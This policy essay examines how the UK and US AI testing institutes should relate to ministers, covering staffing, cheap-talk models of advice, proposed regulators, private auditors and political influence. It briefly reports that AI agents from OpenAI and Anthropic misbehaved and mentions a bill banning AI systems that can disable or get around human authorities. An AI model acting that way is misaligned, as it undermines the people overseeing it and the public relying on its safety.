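The institute could also pay more. An early job advert from the AI Safety Institute offered £85,000 to £135,000, roughly half of it a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The Stack, a technology news site, put the average London civil servant's pay at about £39,000. By 2026 the ceiling was £145,000 for everyone but senior leaders, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many of the staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The higher pay made a public job affordable for them, but they still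 needed other reasons to take it. The advertised contracts ran for only one to two years, so the jobs offered little security.

### What the people who worked there say

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company, told the think tank CEPA that the institute's success came from "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". None of these is a legal protection. He is describing one body, which he helped build, so his list can't show which of the four mattered most or whether also having a statute would have made the institute less successful. He also doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world, however well connected it is at home.

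Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote in 2024 that the shortage of people, especially senior people, was even worse in technical safety work close to policy than in technical safety work in general. He asked many colleagues whether he should move, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

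In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) recalls that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, in which 16 AI companies promised in May 2024 to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. He could comment while the wording could still be changed, whereas an outside institute might have published its criticism too late. Irving says that much of the institute's other influence happens behind the scenes, which is plausible but means outsiders can't check how often ministers took its advice.

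Irving attributes only some of the institute's good work to its place inside government. He thinks other work is good because the institute is an independent research organization with talented people. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up most safety research, because he thought it belonged inside companies with full access to their models. He now calls that "a bad take". He argues that companies' safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers may find the strategies that work. On his account, closeness to government helps with advice on a negotiation but does much less for a long research project on how to control AI agents.

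Hogarth has been more discreet about the frustrations, leaving readers of the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". In *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, Westgarth describes difficulties that may have been similar. A government project that should have been an easy decision spent months going back and forth between policy, legal and commercial teams, who kept asking why it had not gone through open competition. Westgarth concedes that some of the scrutiny improved the project. A prime minister's support can shorten such arguments, but the officials who approve the spending must still follow their own rules.

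The people running the institute wanted a law as well as the prime minister's support. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Jade Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, calling it a critical step toward "the power and independence required" for its work. Ilott had come from the prime minister's office, and Leung, the chief technology officer, later became the prime minister's AI adviser. Both had better access to Downing Street than almost any other researcher or official.

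### Why shared aims make advice more precise

Irving's example is about timing, but economists have a different argument for closeness, about how much a minister can believe. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows something a decision-maker doesn't and wants a slightly different decision. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't check it.

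Suppose the danger of a new AI model is a number t between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. The adviser knows t, but the minister has to choose the strictness of the safeguards, a, without knowing it. She wants a to equal t, and her loss is (a − t)². The adviser is more cautious and wants a to equal t + b, where b measures how far apart their aims are, so his loss is (a − t − b)².

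Suppose b = 0.05 and the true danger is 0.40, so the adviser wants a decision of 0.45. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would report 0.45. She would expect this and subtract 0.05, so he would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But rough categories can still be informative. Suppose the adviser may only say "low" (below 0.133), "middle" (0.133 to 0.467) or "high" (above 0.467), and the minister chooses the midpoint of the category she hears, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. The midpoint of "middle" is closest to the 0.45 he wants, so he does best by telling the truth.

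At each boundary between categories, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so the decision he wants must lie exactly halfway between the two decisions he can get. This requires each category to be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest category has width L, then N categories have a total width of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L must be greater than zero, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, the same limit Dean (2017) derives in *Cheap Talk*. The largest whole number N that satisfies this limit is the most messages the adviser can credibly use.

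| Difference in aims (b) | Most messages (N) | Minister's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 |

With only one message, the adviser says the same thing whatever the danger is. The minister learns nothing and chooses 0.5 every time, as she would without an adviser. The adviser loses too, because his average loss is the minister's plus b². Both would therefore like the minister to trust him more.

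The categories also get wider toward the top. When b is 0.05, "high" covers more than half the scale, so the minister can't tell a serious danger from a catastrophic one. A government that thinks its testers are alarmists would get its vaguest advice about the most dangerous models.

Because b measures a difference in aims, supporters of closeness still have to explain why working closely together would help. They can argue that people who work together every week come to want more similar things, or at least learn how much to discount each other's words. But the difference can shrink because the minister comes to take the danger as seriously as the testers do, or because the testers come to take it as lightly as she does, and the table shows the same improvement in both cases.

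### What the model leaves out

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), distinguishes cheap talk from communication with "hard" information, which the listener can verify. Much of what AI testers produce is hard information. The New York Times describes four testers at the UK institute using thousands of automated prompts to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. A minister who watched that would believe the result whether or not she shared the testers' aims. The cheap-talk model better fits judgments, such as whether criminals would bother to use the method or whether the company's fix is good enough. So the argument for keeping the technical body close to ministers is stronger for its advice than for its measurements.

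The model also treats the adviser's knowledge as fixed, although real testers choose what to investigate. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) covers an adviser who can save effort by studying a problem in less detail. He passes on everything he learns, because he would not have made the effort to learn something he meant to withhold. Testers whose aims differ from the minister's therefore leave some tests undone, which the minister may find harder to notice than a vague report. Closer aims would help here too, though Gailmard and Patty's work suggests that testers also need secure posts before they make the effort.

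The model also leaves out the public. If the minister wants weaker safeguards than the public does, an adviser who agrees with her will help her choose them, and the model would count that as a success. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the model to two listeners and shows that whenever an adviser can tell each of them something useful in private, he can also tell them something useful in public. Publishing may make the advice less precise, but a body that can usefully advise both a minister and the public need not do it all in private.

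### Choosing allies and earning freedom

A minister can also reduce the difference in aims by following what political scientists call the ally principle, which is to delegate a task to the candidate whose views are closest to her own. Majone gave similar advice for when a politician mainly wants expertise. Sunak in effect followed this advice when he released a senior member of his staff to run the taskforce.

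The ally principle depends on conditions that AI policy may not meet. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly many results about delegation assume that every policy's outcome is equally uncertain. But the consequences of keeping a new AI model off the market are easier to predict than those of releasing it. Politicians also delegate to organizations, not to one person. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* extends the usual models to an agency whose members have differing views, and finds that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the ally principle. A prime minister can choose a like-minded director for the UK institute but not its whole technical staff, many of whom gave up a great deal of money because they worry about AI's dangers. The director may then have the same disagreement with the staff that the minister had.

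*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, gives another reason not to start with a statute. It compares three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won the freedom to shape major policies, such as rural mail delivery and the management of national forests, while officials in the Interior Department mostly did not. Presidents could dismiss the heads of all three, so formal protection does not explain the difference. Carpenter found that the successful officials built a reputation for doing something nobody else could do, and won support from many groups. Eventually politicians risked political damage by refusing them.

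The UK institute's hiring freedom grew in much the same way: it got a small exception, used it well and then got a larger one. Irving noticed more generally that people who turn freedom into results tend to get more of it, and that friction with the rest of government fell during his time there. Supporters of engagement can fairly say that a new body has no reputation yet and needs a patron until it has one. But the officials Carpenter studied became hard to control because they had supporters besides their political superiors. His evidence supports starting close to ministers more than it supports depending on them permanently.

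### When the patron leaves

A body that depends on one politician's interest for its money and access may lose both when that politician leaves, and the next one may have other uses for it. Sunak lost a general election in the summer of 2024, about eight months after announcing the UK institute. The institute survived, though later ministers changed its name and scope. The AI Security Institute still lists "Backing from No. 10" among its resources, alongside its funding and computing power, but a prime minister can withdraw that backing without telling anyone. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, expect the new prime minister to have trouble balancing domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation, so even a supportive prime minister may have little time for the institute.

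The period Carpenter studied offers an encouraging precedent. Gifford Pinchot, who led the US Forest Service, was a close ally of President Theodore Roosevelt. Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, dismissed Pinchot in 1910 after Pinchot's public opposition to the interior secretary. The Forest Service carried on without him and still exists. A wide coalition can apparently protect an organization even when it can't protect the director, though the next director may be more reluctant to oppose ministers publicly.

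A patron who stays can influence findings without giving orders. A director who meets the prime minister's staff every week knows which findings make trouble for them, and he may change "serious weakness" to "area for improvement" and think of it as tact. He may also adopt his patron's other worries. TIME reported in 2025 that the British government had reason not to antagonize AI companies, since they could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers were counting on for growth. A tester who keeps hearing this may start to consider it when writing up a result, although it has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous.

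Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this had happened. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, Hogarth publicly supported the change and said the most serious risks were to security, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Sense on Security*. He may well have believed it, since the institute had worked on cyberattacks and weapons from the beginning. But a chair who disagreed and wanted to keep the government's support might have said the same.

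Supporters of engagement reply that a safety body protects nobody if ministers ignore it. They can accept that closeness will distort some findings and still think it worthwhile. Suppose ten dangerous models appear over several years. A distant body reports all ten accurately, and ministers act on two of the reports. A close body softens three of its reports until the models look harmless, but ministers trust it and act on five of the other seven, which makes three more useful decisions than the distant body achieved.

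The three softened reports also do harm, because hospitals and companies may buy models they would otherwise have avoided. If each false reassurance does as much damage as one useful decision prevents, the close body's three softened reports cancel three of its five useful decisions, leaving two, the same as the distant body. If each does less damage, the close body is better. The distant body would move ahead again if a court or a foreign government used even one of the eight reports that ministers ignored.

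The damage depends partly on how much people rely on a clean report. The UK institute limits the damage by refusing to certify any model as safe, so a softened British report should mislead fewer buyers than a false government certificate would. But this helps less if companies mention that their models were tested and leave out the results, as Wählisch warned.

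## The case for dividing the work among separate institutions

One organization can't easily be both insulated from politics and close to ministers, but a government can divide these roles among several. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed this in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). Ministers would decide which risks the country accepts, the UK institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator would make companies comply.

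### Ministers decide, testers measure, a regulator enforces

The MPs admire the UK institute and want to protect the voluntary cooperation it depends on. But they list three things that such cooperation can't guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Better tests would not settle such a disagreement, because the company can release a model even if the institute thinks a safeguard is too weak. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but according to SCL, the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

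The new regulator could require independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants the government to introduce a bill in the next parliamentary session.

Dividing the work makes it easier to know whom to blame. If the institute describes a danger clearly and a minister decides to accept the risk, voters can hold the minister responsible. The institute's testers may also report dangers with less hesitation because they don't have to decide whether to take a product off the market.

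Dividing the work among separate institutions only works if Parliament can question the testers as well as the minister. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director to complain that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute may simply have been busy. But MPs who can't hear from the testers have to rely on the minister's account of what the testers found.

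A British regulator would also have limited reach, since American and Chinese firms build most of the advanced models. It could keep a model off the British market but would struggle to stop a company from training one abroad. A legal right of access would have the same weakness. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. If British law had required access, the companies would have faced contradictory demands from two governments and would probably have obeyed their own. The MPs recognize this jurisdictional problem and also want an international convention.

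### One regulator, or the regulators Britain already has

A different parliamentary committee wants a single organization to do much more. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for an independent statutory body that would monitor AI harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that break the rules. This was one of 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee also wants to ban some uses of AI and require advance approval for other high-risk systems.

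Ordinary people would gain most from this design. Someone who suspects that an AI system unfairly rejected her job application could complain to one body without working out whether her problem concerned privacy, equality or employment. But the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also wants the regulator to set policy, which the business committee would leave largely to ministers. The same officials would then choose the limits and enforce them. A body responsible for job applications, biometric data and catastrophic risks might also spend most of its time on whichever produced the most complaints, and neglect catastrophic risks because catastrophes that have not happened yet produce no complaints.

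ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants the UK institute to become the regulator. It drafted a bill that Sobel introduced in Parliament, separately from his committee's work. According to Pinsent Masons, the bill would ban developing AI systems that can disable or get around human authorities, and offenders could face large fines or prison. Such bills seldom become law without government support. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) also proposed the institute as the regulator, because it already has the technical expertise.

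The argument for making the institute the regulator is serious because few people can test the most advanced models, and a new regulator would have to compete for them with the institute as well as with AI companies. Britain could end up with two weak teams. But regulating would change the institute's work. Its researchers would have to gather evidence that could survive a court challenge, which would leave less time for finding new risks. And once the institute had allowed a model onto the market, any serious flaw it found later would show that its decision had been wrong. The UK institute currently avoids this problem by refusing to declare any model safe.

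For most of this period the government wanted neither design. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). It gave much the same answer in October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament).

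Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended this policy before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He argued that Britain combines testing by the institute before release with enforcement by regulators afterward (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, objected that medicines need approval in advance. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet. When she asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it, his main example was a set of legal conditions on automated decisions.

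Computer Weekly reports that the regulators for communications, data protection and equality would prefer a coordinating body to a single powerful one. A bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would create an AI Authority to coordinate them, look for gaps and monitor risks that cross sectors (Holmes, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, 2026). Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, also opposes a single AI regulator. He wants existing regulators to apply common principles and balance these against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

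Coordination among existing regulators works reasonably well for an AI system with one clear use. A medical regulator knows more about X-rays than an AI regulator would. It works badly for a general model that can help one user with homework and another with a cyberattack, because the danger arises before the model is used in any particular sector. Coordination also can't give regulators abilities that none of them has. Many British regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

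The government's position had softened by August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had misbehaved. Narayan said that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public (Sandle, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*). At the end of November, Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also says that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. That committee could decide which risks are acceptable, as the MPs want ministers to do. It will also be responsible for realising AI's opportunities, so the same ministers would weigh the dangers against the growth they hope for.

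In the United States, three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Since the US center already belongs to the Commerce Department, the same secretary could supervise both the testers and the enforcers, and putting them in separate offices would do little to protect either from that secretary.

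### Would enforcement end voluntary cooperation?

Narayan told Reuters that the UK institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. Gaining powers over models would not make up for losing that access, because the testers would no longer see the models in time.

Suppose a company gains 3 units by showing the institute an unreleased model, because the testers often find flaws it can fix cheaply, but there is a 10 percent chance that they find something serious enough for a regulator to delay the release, which would cost the company 50 units. If the testers are the regulator, the expected cost of 5 units exceeds the gain, so the company avoids them and cooperates only with testers who have no connection to a regulator.

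Making the regulator a separate institution does not change this calculation. If the institute passes everything it finds to the regulator, the company still faces an expected cost of 5. The business committee's plan therefore depends on what information the institute and the regulator share, and on whether companies can refuse access.

American aviation shows how a government can separate collecting safety reports from enforcing rules. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many distrusted a program run by the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names before passing on what it learns, and the regulator generally doesn't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Reports of accidents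 and crimes don't get this protection.

A clearinghouse for AI incidents could work the same way. Developers would report near misses to an organization that can't punish them, and it would warn the others without naming the source. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft and a report without a name seldom identifies anyone. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a description of the model would often identify the company. A clearinghouse would also be poorly suited to handling findings that require immediate action.

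The House bill on the US center would set an even stronger barrier by stopping any government from using what a developer shares with the center to regulate that developer. This would make cooperation safer for companies, but a regulator could then have to discover independently that a model is dangerous when others in government already know it.

The other solution is to make access compulsory. The business committee lists the lack of a legal right to examine models among its ten gaps. With such a right, the expected cost of 5 would not keep the testers out, because the company in the example could no longer refuse to show its model. It could still choose how much to help. Testers benefit from a version with the safeguards removed, early warning of a release, and engineers who will explain why a test keeps crashing. A law can require the first two fairly easily, but help from engineers is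 harder to put into a statute, and lawyers would probably sit in on their calls with testers.

The plan looks strongest if the law guarantees a minimum level of access, and if the institute can discuss ordinary flaws with companies in confidence but must tell the regulator about dangers above a threshold known in advance. Companies would then know what they were risking. Someone would have to set that threshold, however, and the task mixes technical and political judgment more than the committee's division implies.

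### Where measurement stops

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions that sound scientific but that science can't answer. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem raises the rate of mutations in mice by half a percent. The question is clear, but a direct experiment would need about 8 billion mice to answer it with 95 percent confidence, and 195 million even for 60 percent confidence. Another example was the chance of a very unlikely reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running something like a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

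Weinberg thought scientists could speak on such questions, but that their first duty was to say where the science ended, because beyond that point they had no special right to decide.

AI testers face a milder version of the mouse problem. Suppose a minister wants to be 95 percent sure that a model's safeguards fail in fewer than one in a million attempts to misuse it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the testers need about 3/p attempts with no failures, or 3 million. At 60 percent confidence they need about 920,000. Automated prompts are much cheaper than mice, so this is feasible. But the result holds only if the automated attempts resemble those of real attackers, who will look for whatever the testers missed, and running more prompts from the same program can't settle whether they do.

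Even a simple measurement involves value judgments. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 beginners try to break into a practice computer network, half of them with help from a new model. Ten of the 50 with the model succeed, and five of the 50 without it. Before the experiment, the testers had to decide who counted as a beginner, how many hours participants got, and whether to use the public version of the model or one without safeguards. If they had chosen computer science students and given them a month, the numbers would have been different.

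The testers must then decide what the result means. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the same direction roughly one time in ten. Many scientists would report an effect only if that figure were below one in twenty. A tester who follows that custom reports no clear evidence of danger, while one who accepts anything below one in five reports that the model helps attackers. The custom protects science from false discoveries, but it was not designed for cases where missing a real danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

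Whether to delay a model's release depends on the minister's values as well as the institute's evidence. Suppose the institute has seen all the evidence and estimates the probability that the model is dangerous at p. Releasing a dangerous model would do the country harm M, and delaying a harmless one would do it harm D. Delay is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is greater than D/(M + D). A minister who judges M to be nine times D should delay the release if p is above 10 percent, while one who judges the two harms equal should delay it only if p is above 50 percent. If p is 30 percent, these two ministers could both understand and accept the institute's report and still make opposite decisions.

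So the committee's division can work if the institute reports p and the minister chooses M and D. But when testers report that a model "passed" or "exceeded the threshold", as they often do, they have chosen M and D themselves, perhaps without noticing. The business committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among the gaps it identifies. Testers will have to use their own definitions until ministers supply them.

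Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted that governments could draw this line cleanly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied the scientists who advise the US Environmental Protection Agency and Food and Drug Administration. Their work regularly mixed scientific judgment with policy, for example when they had to say whether incomplete evidence on a chemical was good enough to act on. Jasanoff found that advice tended to hold up when scientists and officials negotiated over where the science ended, and that strict attempts to separate science from policy did not prevent disputes. Where they drew the line also mattered politically, because scientists got to answer the questions that people agreed to call scientific.

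Her work is more a warning about the British plan than a refutation of it. Few ministers could write a useful threshold for a cyberattack test, so the institute's staff would draft it and the minister would probably sign what they gave her. That is still better than no signature, because the minister could ask how a stricter or looser threshold would change the result, and could fix the threshold before the test so that neither she nor a company could adjust it after seeing the score.

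The institute can help by publishing the numbers it bases its judgments on. In November 2026 Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks from AI. This lets other experts compare the evidence he received with the conclusions he drew, though he chose which advice to release.

### Which tests a government should run itself

A government that separates testing from enforcement still has to decide whether its own employees should do the testing. In *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from high-risk industries, including nuclear safety and the life sciences. They found that the best division between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the kind of audit.

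The three-step logic for choosing between public and private auditors considers how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information auditors need is, and how much it costs to check a company's claims. The state has more reason to do the work itself when a mistake could kill many people, since a private auditor could never pay for the damage. Sensitive information is also a reason to use public auditors, because every additional firm that holds it could leak it. When claims are expensive to check, a private auditor competing on price is tempted to check less, and its clients may prefer that.

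Advanced AI scores high on all three, but some audits are more demanding than others. In a black-box test, the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. In a white-box test, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box tests lie in between. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model audits, especially gray-box and white-box ones. They think private auditors under public supervision may be more efficient at black-box tests and at checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures and protects its models from theft.

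Under this division, a private firm could check that a developer has the emergency shutdown procedure described in its safety policy. Government testers would examine whether a version of the model without safeguards can help design a biological weapon. This fits the British science ministry's original argument that only governments have the secret information such tests require. Security audits are harder to assign. An auditor who looks for ways to steal a model learns what a thief would want to know, which seems to favor using the state, but other industries have bought security audits from private firms for years.

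The public share of the work would be expensive. Stein and colleagues think a public body's capacity should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration, and that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of employees for AI audits. Such a body would also need extensive access to models and facilities. Even the UK institute falls short of that staffing level, though Britain is smaller, and the US center's budget is far too small to pay for hundreds of experts.

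The comparison can show how older industries divided their audits, but it is an imperfect guide for AI. Regulators of nuclear plants and drugs had decades to learn what a good inspection looks like, while AI testers are still inventing their methods. A private market works better when buyers can recognize good work, which nobody can yet do for many AI tests.

### Licensed private auditors

Some people would give private organizations a much larger role. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out an early version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those outcomes. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would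 supervise a small number of regulators instead of every product.

Independent verification organizations follow the same idea, usually with fewer powers. An organization applies for a license by showing expertise, sound methods and enough independence from the industry. A developer then hires it to check safety claims against an agreed standard. If the developer passes, it gets a certificate and perhaps some legal benefit, and it can lose both if it fails a later check. The government audits the verifiers and can revoke their licenses.

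Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed one of the most detailed versions in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers would volunteer for certification, and their incentive would be protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

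Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because professions and industries that want protection from competition would lobby one. AI can do some of the work of doctors, lawyers, teachers and many others, so an agency with authority over AI in general would attract all such groups, whether or not they cared about risks such as biological weapons. Lawyers, for example, would have reason to support a rule against AI giving legal advice because it would limit their competition, even though it might leave many more people without any advice than it protected from bad advice.

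The argument is strong against the broad regulator that the human rights committee wants. It is weaker against the business committee's proposal, because a regulator that can act only on a few dangerous abilities in the most advanced models has little to offer lawyers or teachers. Private governance has special interests too. A verifier might have only four or five possible clients, all large AI companies. If it has four clients that pay equally, losing one over a critical report would cost it a quarter of its income.

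The best evidence on this danger comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and could choose and pay the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at about 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

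The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of plants and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. They also sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, but it does show that private auditors can report honestly when the company being audited doesn't control their income.

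An AI verification scheme could copy much of this. The government could collect a fee from every developer, assign the verifiers itself and repeat some of their tests. Tests are harder to repeat when the verdict depends on judgment, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. But automated tests leave records, and a second team can run the same prompts on the same model.

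Letting developers choose their verifier is risky even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each licensed verifier has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try only one verifier has a 20 percent chance of getting a certificate. If it can quietly try five, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Requiring developers to disclose every attempt would help, although they might still get informal opinions before formally hiring a verifier.

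The licensing body could have trouble being strict as well. If only three verifiers exist and one does poor work, revoking its license might leave several developers without a certificate, and the government would have to explain why it licensed the verifier. The draft Great American AI Act would have the US center both license verifiers and evaluate models. The center would have the expertise to recognize bad work, but also a reason not to draw attention to its own licensing mistakes.

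Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a further division for Britain. The UK institute would help set the technical requirements for firms that check AI systems in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already assesses testing and certification organizations in other fields, would certify the firms that meet them, so the institute would not have to judge companies it had helped to train. Many of these companies might still use the institute's tools, because other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free testing software.

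Their proposal also has a commercial purpose. The government has estimated that the British AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help domestic firms win that business. They acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. An institute responsible for helping British auditors grow may find it awkward to announce that a leading British auditor missed a serious flaw, so the government should give that job to another body.

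### A laboratory between government and the market

American law already provides for an organization between a government office and a private auditor, called a federally funded research and development center. Each center works for a government agency under a long-term agreement, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which develops defense technology, is one example. Federal purchasing rules let these centers see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors can't. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use their privileged position to compete with private firms.

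An AI testing laboratory of this kind could pay salaries above the usual civil service limits, work with classified information, and supply evidence to a regulator without becoming one. It would not need fees from the companies whose models it tested. Its researchers would not report to the commerce secretary day to day, and a secretary who wanted to replace its director would have to go through the organization that runs it.

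A safety body set up as a federally funded research center would still depend on the agency that pays for it. The agreements last no more than five years at a time, and the sponsor can reduce the work or decline to renew them. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several such centers, also maintains the public list of known software flaws that security teams around the world use to decide what to fix. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract for the list was about to expire. The service came within a day of losing its funding before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract, even though nobody had accused MITRE of publishing the wrong flaw.

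## Closeness to ministers and influence on decisions: the British and American record

Supporters of political engagement expect a safety body that is close to political leaders to influence their decisions, while supporters of insulation expect those leaders to control the body. The UK institute and the US center both moved closer to the heads of their governments in 2025 and 2026, and journalists, legislators and companies documented much of what followed.

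"Influence" is too vague a word for judging the British and American testing bodies. Ministers consult a body when they ask for its evidence before deciding something. This is easy to document and commits them to little, because they can still do what they had already planned. A body changes a decision when ministers do something they would not otherwise have done. That is much harder to establish, though it helps if they had announced a different plan beforehand or relied on a finding that only the body had. A body is free to publish if it can release findings that ministers dislike, so a series of reports that suited everyone in government is weak evidence of that freedom.

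### The US center: a new mission and a four-day director

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed the center's name and mission in June 2025, he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries. Observers expected the center to drop safety work and help companies move faster. But FedScoop noted at the time that its main job looked much the same. It was still testing models the following spring, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

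So the secretary decided which risks the center would look for, and seems to have left the testing to its staff. It is less clear how free they were to publish. In September 2025 and May 2026 the center published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, later praised the evaluations for exposing security flaws and showing how Chinese models compared with American ones. An administration that wanted to beat China had good reason to welcome those reports, so they don't show whether the center could have published equally critical findings about an American model.

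The next intervention apparently came from the White House. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. In the Commerce Department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Neither account mentions any complaint about his technical work.

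Around the same time, Lutnick invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center jointly with him, CNA reported in October. If closeness brings influence, the center should have had more say in decisions from that spring onward.

### Consulted, but hardly heeded

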